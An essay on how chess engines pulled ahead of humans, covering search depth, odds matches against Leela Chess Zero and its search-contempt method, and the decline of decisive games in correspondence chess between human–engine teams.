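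Faster computers and better search let chess engines look further ahead. If an engine considers two moves per turn on average, each extra half-move doubles the work, so searching 17 half-moves ahead instead of 12 takes 32 times as much. Joseph Hoane of the Deep Blue team told Horgan that computers were doubling in speed every 18 months. At that pace, hardware alone would provide the five doublings in seven and a half years. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, already thought a redesigned chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion.

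Deeper search dealt with errors like Fritz's bishop move in Bilbao, but it was much less practical against Kasparov's plan. The pawns locked 34 half-moves before his a-pawn reached a6, and extending a search from 12 half-moves to 34 would take about four million times as much computation. An engine has to recognize from the position itself that only one side has a plan.

Learned evaluation made this possible. A network trained on the results of many games can give a locked position a low value because similar positions usually ended badly, even if the search finds no immediate threat. The Internet Chess Club's *A Chronology of Computer Chess* (2025) describes how AlphaZero, which learned by self-play, surpassed the leading engine Stockfish in 2017, and how Leela Chess Zero brought the approach to open-source chess. By 2017 the even-game matches had been over for 11 years, so learned evaluation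 can't explain the results of 2004 to 2006. Those came from deeper search, improved hand-written evaluations, and openings that kept the engines out of positions they played badly. Learned evaluation may have closed off the remaining opportunities for human players.

Endgame tables also took away a traditional defence, the fortress, because they show whether it holds. They probably mattered less than search in actual matches. Deep Blue had tables for all positions with up to five pieces, but Campbell and colleagues say the tables played no critical role against Kasparov.

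### The rating gap and the baseline

In July 2020, AI Impacts found that the best engine was rated 676 points above the highest human rating, which gives the human an expected score of 2%. Engines have improved since then, so the gap is probably larger today. But the engine's rating comes from a Swedish list, and the two ratings are based on largely separate pools of players. If the Swedish list were 100 points too high relative to human ratings, the human's expected score would be 3.5%. If it were 100 points too low, the expected score would be 1.1%. There are no recent games on equal terms between humans and engines to check the list against.

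The older matches allow a rough comparison with the baseline, in which the machine's lead grows by 50 points a year.

| Year | Games | Human points | Expected if equal in 1997 | Expected if equal in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 | – |
| 2003 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 12 | 3½ | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| 2005 | 18 | 4½ | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| 2006 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

If humans and machines had been equal in 1997, the humans should have scored about 6½ points in these 54 games, but they scored 19. Either the machines were still behind in 1997, or their lead over humans grew much more slowly than their lead over older programs. If the two sides are instead assumed to have been equal in 2003, the humans did somewhat worse than expected, scoring 10 points rather than 13.4, though several of them were weaker than Kasparov and Kramnik.

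The 36 games from 2004 to 2006 are too few to measure the rate of decline. If they are treated as independent games between two fixed opponents, the 95% confidence interval for the human score is about 18% to 38%, which corresponds to a machine lead of 90 to 260 rating points. Leading players' later serious matches against engines were mostly handicap matches, which cannot narrow that range.

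## Chess with the engine starting a piece down

After the even-game matches ended, strong players could still have a competitive game against an engine that gave odds by starting without a pawn or a piece. The handicap needed for an even score has grown quickly since 2020, though it depends heavily on how long the human has to think.

These games usually have time limits such as 15+10, which gives each player 15 minutes for the whole game plus 10 seconds for each move. Players call 15+10 games rapid, 3+2 and 5+3 games blitz, and 1+1 games bullet. Classical chess gives each player an hour or more.

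### From two pawns to a queen

Rybka gave grandmasters a pawn in matches in 2007 and 2008, and Komodo, another leading engine, played Hikaru Nakamura with a handicap in 2016. Results were mixed in rapid matches where the engine started two pawns down. Jorden van Foreest beat Stockfish 2–1 in 2020, according to *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (Kaufman, 2024). Nakamura lost 6½–1½ to Komodo with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move, according to *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match* (Kaufman, 2024).

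Many of the figures for later matches come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds versions of Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine that learned by self-play. He hosts them on his home computers, writes their opening books, tunes their settings and tests new versions, so he knows them well but is not an independent judge of them.

| Date | Match | Engine's handicap | Time limit | Score (humans first) |
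|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr. 2020 | Smerdon – Komodo | knight | 15+10 | 5–1 |
| 2021–22 | Wirig, Perelshteyn, Finegold – Komodo Dragon | knight | 15+10 | 14–7 |
| Mar. 2024 | Navara – Leela | knight | 5+3, 3+2, 3+1 | 7–3 |
| Autumn 2024 | Lenderman – Leela | knight | 15+10 | 3–15 |
| Jan. 2025 | Benjamin – Leela | knight | classical | 4½–3½ |
| May 2025 | Nakamura – Leela | knight | 3+2 | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura – Leela | rook | 3+2 | 4½–9½ |
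| Nov. 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem – Leela | rook | 90+30 | 9–22 |
| Mar. 2026 | Xiong – Leela | queen for knight | 3+1 | 20–14 |

Starting a knight down, Komodo lost all four matches it played against grandmasters between 2020 and 2022, and the grandmasters scored 19 points out of 27 in total. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) lists the match scores.

David Navara, then 65th in the world, also won comfortably against Leela. Sadler (2024), a grandmaster who commentated on the match, reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara had played through more than 250 of the program's games. Navara set himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens where possible, keep the position simple, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. He won the first two games at 5+3 so easily that he offered to play faster. He then scored 4½ out of 6 at 3+2, but only ½ out of 2 at 3+1.

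Navara's sixth game shows how an extra piece can fail to win. He had a knight and pawns against pawns alone, but was short of time. Leela advanced a pawn, his king captured it, and the game was drawn by stalemate because Leela had no legal move.

By the start of November an improved version had beaten Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) calls the match unofficial, but says that no grandmaster had ever lost an official knight-odds match at 15+10. Joel Benjamin did better in January 2025, in what Leela Chess Zero billed as the first knight-odds exhibition at a classical time limit. He won the first two games, lost one and drew five. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* calls Leela's draw in the last game a miracle escape from a losing endgame.

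Blitz results were far worse for the humans. Nakamura won his first knight-odds game in May 2025, then lost 13 of the other 15. He still did better than his peers. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Nakamura then lost a rook-odds match 9½ to 4½, although he had White in 8 of the 14 games (Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

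### Why ordinary engines give odds badly

An ordinary engine searches for the move that does best against the opponent's best reply. When it starts a knight or a queen down, every move probably loses against perfect replies, so its evaluation hardly distinguishes a line where the human must find several difficult moves from one where any sensible move wins.

This matters most for exchanges. Kaufman points out that being behind 9 units of material to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, because the stronger player has more pieces left to create problems with. An engine that evaluates both positions as lost has little reason to avoid the exchanges that lead from the first to the second.

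*GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024) gives an example in which Black could either give up a rook or make a king move that allowed a hidden forced checkmate. An engine that assumes perfect replies gives up the rook to avoid the checkmate. Kaufman thinks the king move is better, because giving up the rook amounts to resigning, while even a grandmaster could easily miss the checkmate.

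Searching more positions can therefore make an engine worse at giving odds. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports tests of Leela at queen odds against a fixed opponent. With the usual search, Leela won 23% of its games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35% at 800 and 25% at 20,000. Past a certain point, it found the refutations of its own traps and went back to playing like a normal engine. The developers had to limit it to about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

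A separate problem was that the networks had learned from games in which both sides started with all their pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play got much worse as more material was missing, especially bishops. The network evaluated positions as if the missing bishop were still there and overlooked pawns it could no longer defend.

### What the odds versions change

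The developers tackled these problems in three stages, starting in 2023 with a setting called contempt. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes how contempt adjusts these estimates for the two players' ratings. The first knight-odds program was set to use a rating of 3300 for itself and 2800 for its opponent, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023). By the Elo formula, a 500-point lead gives an expected score of 95% in games played without odds.

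With this adjustment, the engine can rate a complicated position a knight down as promising while still rating a simple one as lost. Suppose one line exchanges queens and leaves the human a position that a player of that strength would win 95 times out of 100. If another line keeps the queens on, the same player would win only 60 times out of 100. Both lines lose against perfect play, but the second gives the engine many more chances. Contempt did not change which moves the network suggested first, so the search had to examine around 10,000 positions before the setting had its full effect.

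In the second stage, the developers trained networks on odds games. They took a strong existing network and had it play a piece down against networks that imitate human players. In Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kolby McGowan, who generated some of these games, explains that the two sides never switch colors, so the network learns to give odds with one color and to predict human moves from the other. Each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, whereas starting from scratch would have taken millions.

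The third stage, search contempt, changed the search itself. Leela adds one position to its search tree at a time, starting from the current position and choosing a move at each step until it reaches a new position. The usual rule chooses the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

*Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions examined after that move, *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gave it in advance, *N* is the number of visits to the position so far, *N*(*a*) is the number of those visits that went to that move, and *c* is a constant. The second term favors moves with a high *P*(*a*) and few visits. As visits accumulate, the first term dominates, and the search concentrates on each side's best moves.

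Joshi keeps this rule for Leela's own moves. For the opponent's moves, the search follows the rule only for a fixed number of visits. It then freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies and picks every later reply at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be.

For example, suppose Leela is evaluating a trap that only one reply refutes. After ten visits, the search has tried a natural but losing reply eight times and the refutation twice. An ordinary search would give nearly all of the next thousand visits to the refutation and soon rate the trap as worthless. With search contempt, the refutation still gets 20% of the visits. If the trap wins after the natural reply and loses after the refutation, its value stays at about 80%. The extra visits still improve Leela's own moves in both lines.

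In Joshi's queen-odds test, this search won 37% of games when it examined 100 positions per move, 58% at 800 and 82% at 20,000, so deeper search now helped. He estimates that it gained about 150 rating points against humans online. McGowan describes a later version that splits the search between the frozen replies and ordinary search, because a crude model of the opponent can cause Leela to blunder.

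### Rook odds at a classical time limit

The best evidence at slow time limits comes from an event at a Jerusalem chess club on November 29, 2025. Each of the nineteen players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to take every game seriously. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* notes that the event also ruled out cheating, which is hard to prevent online. Most players used real boards and entered their moves on the website Lichess when ready.

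Leela played at blitz speed, running up to 12 games at once on one graphics card in Kaufman's home and the rest on an older card. Thirty-one of the 38 games were at rook odds. The opponents in those games had an average rating of 2166. The strongest was Yannay Ben Ari, who was rated 2463 and held the title of international master, one below grandmaster.

Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a score of 71% and a performance rating of 2321. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval for the rating is wide, from about 2220 to 2460 if the games are independent.

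The result may also understate Leela's strength against established players. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings. Against the nine titled players, Leela won 9 games, drew 5 and lost 3, a performance rating of 2417. Kaufman has seen Leela perform better against stronger players elsewhere too, and he attributes this to draws. Leela is set up for an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so it often repeats moves when the opening goes badly, and weaker players accept the draw while stronger ones play on.

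The humans who won traded pieces to reach winning endgames. The losers rarely made obvious blunders, but Leela kept the position complicated until they overlooked something or ran short of time. No human won with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, and some lost with scores of 90 to 92%. The comparison is partly circular, because the score falls when a move reduces the player's estimated winning chances, and a player who keeps a winning position avoids large reductions.

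The remaining seven games are too few to show much. Leela won both of its games at knight odds, including one against Ben Ari. It won one game, drew three and lost one when giving two knights, and one of the draws was due to a computer crash. Its performance rating in those five games was only 1743, but three of them were against underrated juniors.

From this event, Kaufman estimates that a human needs a rating of about 2400 for a fair classical match at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. He adds roughly 100 points if the players have 45 minutes instead of 90, or if the pieces start in a random arrangement. The results against titled players fit the rook figure, but Jerusalem provides much less support for the knight figure because the only relevant game there was the one against Ben Ari. Benjamin's narrow win earlier in the year is compatible with the knight figure.

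### A queen for a knight

Leela could give much larger odds at blitz. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat it over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours, with Leela starting without its queen and the human without the queenside knight. Entrants needed an established Lichess blitz rating above 2500. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played mainly with three minutes a side and no extra time per move. Kaufman then allowed games with three minutes a side and one extra second per move.

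Grandmasters and international masters played over 400 more games at 3+1 before Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a score of 20–14. Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, had lost on his first day. Felix Xie came closest among the others with 25–32, and nobody else scored much above 30%. Leela used a network trained for rook odds and took only one or two seconds a move. Its performance rating at 3+1 was about 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale.

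Xiong's score suggests that queen for knight is close to the break-even handicap for one of the world's best blitz players, but it doesn't prove that he was stronger than Leela at these odds. An evenly matched player would score at least as well over 34 games up to about one time in five, and the prize went to the first success among many attempts. Players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, and Kaufman thinks that even one extra second per move helped them a great deal.

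A second challenge, with Leela giving two knights, opened on March 21 at three minutes a side. The prize was for the first player with an overall plus score and at least ten wins. Kaufman's announcement, made the day before, contains his forecast but no result. He thought two knights was a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight, and expected winning to again take someone who had been rated over 2700.

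### What thinking time does to the gap

Extra time helps the human more than the engine because a player with an extra piece mainly needs to avoid mistakes, and can use the additional time to check for traps. Leela already finds most traps within seconds, and in Jerusalem it kept playing at blitz speed while its opponents had up to two hours.

The first knight-odds program already did much better in fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates the program's FIDE-scale performance at about 2630 in rapid and 2700 in blitz. At 1+1 (one minute per player plus one second per move), the program won 178 games, drew 2 and lost none against opponents with an average online rating of 2560.

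The difference is larger at rook odds. In blitz games, mostly at 3+2, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50 between February and December 2025. Their average rating was 2714, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2909, 588 points above its performance in Jerusalem. Kaufman says that play in slow chess is usually about 500 points stronger than in blitz, and concludes that giving odds makes time matter even more.

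The data do not establish that extra effect, because with this number of games the difference could be anywhere from about 440 to 730 points, which includes the usual 500. The opponents also differed greatly in strength, and Leela's performance tends to rise with the strength of its opponents. When the comparison includes only the titled players in Jerusalem, the difference is 492 points.

Time clearly makes a large difference. In a 60-move game, 90+30 gives each side two hours, which is 24 times the five minutes that 3+2 gives, or between four and five doublings. The measured difference of 588 points comes to about 130 points per doubling, while a rule of thumb the Leela developers use to estimate playing strength adds only 50.

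The developers also use time as a handicap, which is much easier to adjust than material. If a player can beat Leela at knight odds in a slow game, some faster time limit should make the match even. Kaufman put that limit between 3+1 and 3+2 for Navara, and a year later he guessed 10+5 for Nakamura.

Some critics doubt that the fast games show anything. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects that blitz and bullet make it too easy to blunder, and asks for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replies that titled players are hard to recruit for long games with modest prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He also thinks that a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as someone rated 2200 at 30+10. On that view, the blitz results are informative, but about much weaker chess than the players' titles suggest.

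Casual online games have other biases. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing continue. Players may also copy Leela's fast pace even when they have plenty of time. Both habits would make Leela look stronger, and offering prize money only partly corrects for them.

### Better chess or better exploitation

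In April 2024 Kaufman estimated that a well-prepared player rated 2300 would break even with Leela at knight odds in classical chess. His estimate in December 2025 was 2600. That is a rise of 180 points a year, more than three times the 50 assumed in the baseline for even games. Both estimates are rough, but the difference is too large for general engine progress to be the likely cause.

A network that plays better in even games isn't necessarily better at knight odds. For the match with Navara, Leela's developers used their newest network, which was stronger at normal chess. Kaufman says they later concluded that it was weaker at knight odds than an older network, and switched back.

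Search contempt can even choose moves that are serious mistakes against an opponent who finds the right reply. Joshi shows an example from an even game between two copies of the program. A rook move would have kept the balance, but the program pushed a pawn because its search was based on very weak replies. The network alone evaluated the resulting position as level, but the true value was about −0.82 on a scale where −1 is a certain loss.

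The odds programs do more than exploit human weaknesses. Kaufman argues that avoiding even exchanges is right against any weaker opponent. He reports that the programs are far better than normal engines at giving odds to networks trained on human games, and that they have a smaller but clear advantage when the opponent is a traditional engine. The first result is unsurprising, because the developers trained the programs against networks of the same type. The second would be better evidence of generally stronger play, but he gives no scores for it.

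He also found in 2024 that full-strength Leela, starting without one of its knights, was fairly evenly matched with a version of Leela that examined only one position per move. He considers this weaker version roughly as strong as a grandmaster in fast games. A computer opponent of about that strength seems to need a similar head start, which suggests that Leela exploits shallow calculation in general. However, full-strength Leela may be unusually good at finding what a weaker version of itself misses.

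An engine can win from a lost position only if its opponent makes mistakes. A player who starts with an extra rook can often make several and still be winning. Kaufman says that humans lose partly by blundering and partly by being gradually outplayed, and that blunders matter more at queen odds. The break-even handicap therefore measures how much of an advantage a person loses under pressure within a given time. It grows when an engine gets better at creating that pressure, even if its play in games without a handicap stays the same.

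Engines at the time of the early odds matches could have given larger handicaps than the results suggest. Komodo lost to grandmasters at knight odds years after humans had stopped winning serious even games, but it lacked the methods that later made Leela much better at giving odds. With those methods, an equally strong engine might have beaten the same grandmasters.

People can learn this form of chess too. Navara did much better than Kaufman's calculations had predicted, and Kaufman thought Navara's preparation might be the reason. In the discussion of the online data, a player with a blitz rating of about 2470 reports losing the first few games at queen odds, working out how to play, and reaching a score above 50% after about 70 games at 5+3. Pablo Restrepo lost 9 of 14 blitz games at rook odds but drew the other 5. In one draw, he locked the pawns and shuffled his king between two squares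 for most of the game's 125 moves.

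## Correspondence chess and teams of humans with engines

A person can get help from an engine instead of taking a handicap. In live games, it was already doubtful by 2006 whether a human–engine team (a centaur) could outscore the same engine playing alone. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, people apparently made a difference until the late 2010s. Since then, nearly every game between the best teams has been a draw.

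### Advanced Chess and freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov introduced Advanced Chess, in which both players use computers, in León, Spain, in June 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov each had an hour per game and could consult the engine Fritz 5 and a database of past games. The six-game match ended 3–3. Kasparov later recalled beating Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, so the computers seem to have cancelled much of his advantage. Because both players had the same help, the match couldn't show whether either of them with Fritz played better than Fritz alone.

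Freestyle tournaments came closer to a test because they allowed any combination of people and engines, including engines alone. The main series had eight events between 2005 and 2008. Grandmasters entered the 2005 event, but two American amateurs who knew chess software well won it under the name ZackS. In 2010 Kasparov generalized from this result, arguing that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat either a strong computer alone or a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

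The amateurs' win over the grandmasters supports the comparison between the two kinds of team, but the results of the next event weakened the claim about computers on their own. According to Nickel, in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Zor_champ, which ran on the multiprocessor machine Hydra, won against a field of about 150 participants. Nickel calls Zor_champ a team, so somebody may have influenced Hydra's moves. Vasik Rajlich, playing with his own engine Rybka, finished second, and Rybka finished third without assistance.

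Rajlich finished one place above his own engine, the closest thing to a controlled comparison in these results. One place in one tournament is too little to measure his contribution, and the two entries may have used different hardware. The time limit also gave people little chance to help. Each side had 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, and Nickel expected the organizers to return to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move so that humans could play a more constructive role. In a 60-move game, the longer limit would give each side 75 minutes instead of 50.

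Entries led by people won all six remaining events, and Rajlich led the winning entry in two of them. Human help probably still had some value, although the winners may also have had better hardware or opening preparation. In 2017 the engine Zor won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third.

Kasparov's rule is hard to refute because it doesn't define a better process independently of the results. If an amateur's team loses to an engine, a defender of the rule can always say that the team's process wasn't good enough. If the rule means that amateurs with a good method should expect to finish ahead of the best engines, tournament results support it only for 2005 and perhaps a few years afterwards.

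### How correspondence players use engines

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines, databases and endgame tables. Its standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves, so a player can leave an engine running on one position for days. A world championship final normally has 17 players, who each play 16 games, for a total of 136.

Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*, interviewed Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth in the United States, about how he works. Morrow plays out the engine's suggested plans, judges the resulting positions, and goes back to look for alternatives. He also has the engine analyze moves that neither of them had considered, sorting them in a notepad by type of piece. He does not always choose the move the engine rates highest. He had used the same computer since 2008 and thought that merely copying an engine on powerful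 hardware could earn a decent rating but would not take anyone to the top.

Most of this work is deciding where the engine should search, which may not require much strength at ordinary chess. One reader replied to the interview that chess knowledge is largely irrelevant for centaurs, which fits the success of ZackS. The reader gave the example of Anson Williams, a leading freestyle player whose own rating had been about 1600.

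The list of world champions suggests that some players did this work much better than others. Aleksandr Dronov won the finals that began in 2007, 2011 and 2015. Three titles in fields of about 17 players are hard to attribute to luck, and his opponents could use strong engines too. The difference may have been his judgment, the hours he spent or the computers he owned.

### Edwards's rook move against Cruzado Duenas

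Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, gives examples of people seeing further than the engines of the time. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a game he played as White against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, who was rated 2594. After 20 moves, each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and six pawns. White's bishop moved on light squares and Black's on dark squares, so neither could contest a square the other controlled.

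An opening book from 2014 recommended castling here, and the engines preferred it because it leads to an ending with queens and bishops in which White is a pawn ahead. Edwards considers that ending a complete draw. Black can block White's pawns on the dark squares, and White's bishop cannot drive the blockading pieces away.

Edwards played his rook from d5 to b5 instead, attacking Black's queen. A pawn on c4 protected the rook. When Black's rook captured White's rook, the pawn recaptured and became a passed pawn on b5, meaning no black pawn could block or capture it on its way to the last rank. Each side then took one more pawn, and they exchanged queens on moves 31 and 32.

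Edwards did not have the extra pawn that castling would have given him, but both sides still had a rook, and the passed pawn tied Black's king to the area around b6. White's king left c4 after move 50, crossed the board through d5 and e6, and captured a pawn on h5 on move 66. Black resigned 11 moves later.

Apart from exchanges in progress, material was level from move 25 until the king took that pawn. An engine that only counted pieces would have had to search 90 half-moves ahead to find the gain. Real engines also valued passed pawns and active kings, so they didn't need to search that far, but Edwards says the correct evaluation was still well beyond the depth they could reach. A person didn't need to calculate that far either. Edwards recognized that the extra pawn after castling was worthless, which gave him a reason to spend his time on other moves.

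The result shows that a player could choose a move the engines of the time ranked lower and still beat a highly rated opponent who was free to use them. The result alone doesn't prove that the rook move was winning, because Black had more than 50 later chances to go wrong.

Another of Edwards's examples is weaker evidence of human judgment. In 2017 he beat Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion, with a bishop move on move 12 that he had prepared before the game. The move at first appears to lose a piece, and its strength becomes clear only four moves later, when the bishop captures a pawn on h7. Engines and human players had missed it. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position a month later and chose a different move. But eight half-moves is a short search for an engine, and one that spent longer on the bishop move would probably have found the idea.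 Edwards's contribution was to make the engine keep searching, and additional hardware might have had the same effect.

### The 32nd world championship

Edwards won the 32nd title, played from 2020 to 2022, with 2 wins and 14 draws. MercerMe's *Hopewell resident is correspondence chess champ* reports that four players finished with nine points and that Edwards won on a tie-break. Neither of his wins seems to have come from outplaying his opponent. One came from the opponent's clerical error, apparently in entering a move. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, often in satisfactory positions.

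Jon Edwards had a plan for winning. Carter (2023), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, quotes him as saying that with Black he looked for the quickest and cleanest draw, which he got in all eight games. With White he kept as many pieces as possible on the board within a fixed pawn structure. Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, explains that engines fall short at long-term planning in such structures, and denies that he succeeded because of his powerful computers.

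Edwards tried hardest against Sergey Osipov. He wanted to force Black's b-pawn down to b3 and then attack on the other side of the board with both rooks. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Edwards maneuvered for 38 such moves before Black advanced the pawn to b5. *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, a discussion among chess programmers, quotes him as saying that no computer would consider or find this sequence.

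He thought that forcing the pawn one square further would take more than 50 moves, so he changed his plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. According to The Spectator, he spent thousands of hours trying to win one game, presumably this one. An engine may well have been unable to find his maneuvers, but Osipov's team still held the draw, so the game doesn't show that engines can't defend against plans they can't find.

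### Decisive games in the world finals

Wins used to be common. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards recently checked his own older games with neural-network engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. When both players can catch such errors before sending a move, each has much less to exploit.

| Final | Dates | Champion's wins | Decisive games |
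|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–11 | 6 | at least 19 of 136 |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 3 | at least 6 of 136 |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 2 | 17 of 136, 13 of them lost by one player |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | title shared by ten | probably 10 of 136, all forfeits |
| 34th | since Dec. 2024 | in progress | 0 of about 73 finished |

The figures for the two earliest finals are minimums. In ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, the top four players won 19 of their 58 games and lost none. In ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*, the champion won three games and the last-placed player lost three other games.

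*32nd ICCF WC statistics* counts 17 decisive games in the 32nd final. Excluding the games of one player, who lost 13 of them, only 4 of the remaining 120 games were decisive, or 3%. The Spectator recognizes only one of these, Osipov's win over Thomas Schwetlick, as an ordinary decisive game.

A participant in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the Lichess forum, says that the 33rd final had 126 draws and no decisive games. This can't be the complete result, because a field of 17 plays 136 games. If all of them had been draws, all 17 players would have tied on eight points, but only ten share the title. Judging from these totals, the likeliest explanation for the ten missing games is that one player failed to finish them and the ten opponents, now joint champions, each received a win. In that case, every game played to the end was a draw.

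On August 23, Tani (2026) wrote in the ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" The remaining games are more likely to include wins, because players who see no winning chances often agree to a draw early.

Much lower-rated teams also draw most of their games. In ICCF's *WS/MN/B/34*, a 13-player event that began in 2021, the players placed sixth or lower were rated about 2300, and only 4 of their 68 games were decisive.

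### What ICCF has changed

Edwards reports that ICCF's 2023 congress in Amsterdam considered a new tie-break, which he hoped would encourage more competitive play. In its 2026 rules, ICCF set out preliminaries, semifinals and a final for a new world title in Chess960, a form of chess that starts with the back-row pieces shuffled. It also added a tournament every two years for its highest-rated players. Chess960 removes much of the opening preparation that Morrow blames for the draws, whether or not the draws were ICCF's reason for introducing the title.

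Some events also restrict draw offers. ICCF's *Horst Rittner Team Tournament Final Board 4* allows each player one offer every ten moves. Such a rule can have only a limited effect, because some draws don't depend on an offer. In the 32nd final, players agreed to 77 of the 119 draws, but 25 ended when a position occurred three times and 17 when the seven-piece endgame tables showed a draw.

### Whether a team can be worse than its engine

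A human–engine team can play better or worse than the engine alone, because the human sometimes overrides the engine's move. A common argument is that the team cannot be worse, since the human can always accept the engine's move, but this is guaranteed only if the human accepts every move, in which case the human adds nothing.

Suppose that a fraction *g* of a player's overrides are good and raise the expected score by *a* on average, while the rest lower it by *b*. Overriding the engine pays only if *g* · *a* is greater than (1 − *g*) · *b*, or

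*g* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If a good override of the engine gains 0.02 points and a bad one loses 0.10, the player has to be right more than 83% of the time to benefit on average. As engines improve, correcting them gains less, but a blunder in a drawn position still loses half a point. The required accuracy therefore rises toward 100%, and few people could know that they had reached it.

Participants in the Lichess discussion disagree about a recent loss in an ICCF qualifying event. One argues that it shows teams still make mistakes even with five days per move, so engines must have room to improve. Another replies that the losing move was a blunder worth about six pawns, which even the weak engine in a web browser rejects immediately. The discussion also covers the only decisive game among 137 in a 2024 Candidates event, where the losing move was not among the engine's top five suggestions.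 If these descriptions are right, both losing players would have done better to play the engine's choice.

These examples are biased against the humans because bad overrides are easier to notice. They can cause rare losses, which people examine, while an override that saves a difficult position leads to just another draw.

People can also help without overruling the engine's final judgment. They can choose an opening that an opponent has handled badly, as Edwards did against Osipov, or tell the engine to spend more time on an unpromising move. One participant in the Lichess discussion considers such guidance essential in the opening, where the number of possible positions is still growing and engines can't search to the end of the complications. Edwards thinks engines are weakest at the transition from the opening to the middlegame.

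In 2007, Morrow was one of about 20 people who teamed up to beat Gert Jan Timmerman, a former correspondence world champion, with engines allowed on both sides. They divided the possible lines among themselves and reported what they found. Morrow thought that no human or engine of the time could have produced the game alone. But the team presumably also had about 20 computers, so it is unclear how much of the win came from the players' ideas and how much from the extra computing power.

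Correspondence players' confidence in their own contribution is weak evidence too. In 2018 Morrow doubted that self-taught engines such as AlphaZero and Leela could catch up with the knowledge in databases of correspondence games. Five years later, Edwards named Leela as one of the engines that had made wins rare. Morrow was more accurate about draws, predicting that within 25 years a careful player with a good database and the strongest engine would effectively play perfect chess, and that players could avoid defeat altogether well before then.

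### Why draws do not settle the argument

A long run of draws could mean that engines at this time limit no longer make losing mistakes and humans add nothing. It could also mean that engines working alone would still lose, say, 2% of their games, but humans correct all the mistakes that would lose them. If chess is a draw under perfect play, as most experts believe, even a perfect adviser could not beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake.

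If the 126 draws from the 33rd final and the roughly 73 from the 34th are treated as independent games, the true rate of decisive games between teams is probably below 1.5%. The finals don't show how often the engines would have lost without their human partners, because none of the engines are known to have played alone.

A participant in the Lichess discussion proposes entering ICCF events with Stockfish 17.1, running it for three minutes a move and playing every move it suggests. He expects it to draw every game but knows of nobody who has tried. If the engine lost games that teams of humans with engines usually draw, the teams would be adding something, though perhaps only more computing time. A test of the human's contribution would have to give the unassisted engine the same hardware and number of days as the teams.

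If an engine playing without human help drew every game, the experiment would show that a human is not needed to avoid losing, but not whether a human with an engine could win more often from a position where winning is possible. Engine tournaments already use such positions. According to the discussion, their organizers choose openings in which White's advantage is worth about one pawn, so that a win and a draw are roughly equally likely, and have each engine play both sides. At an advantage of 0.8 pawns, almost every pair of games would end in two draws.

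A team could play against its own engine from these openings. If White were equally likely to win or draw, a 53% score for the team would be distinguishable from chance after about 280 games, roughly twice as many as are played in a correspondence world championship final.

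## Go from AlphaGo to the handicap matches of 2026

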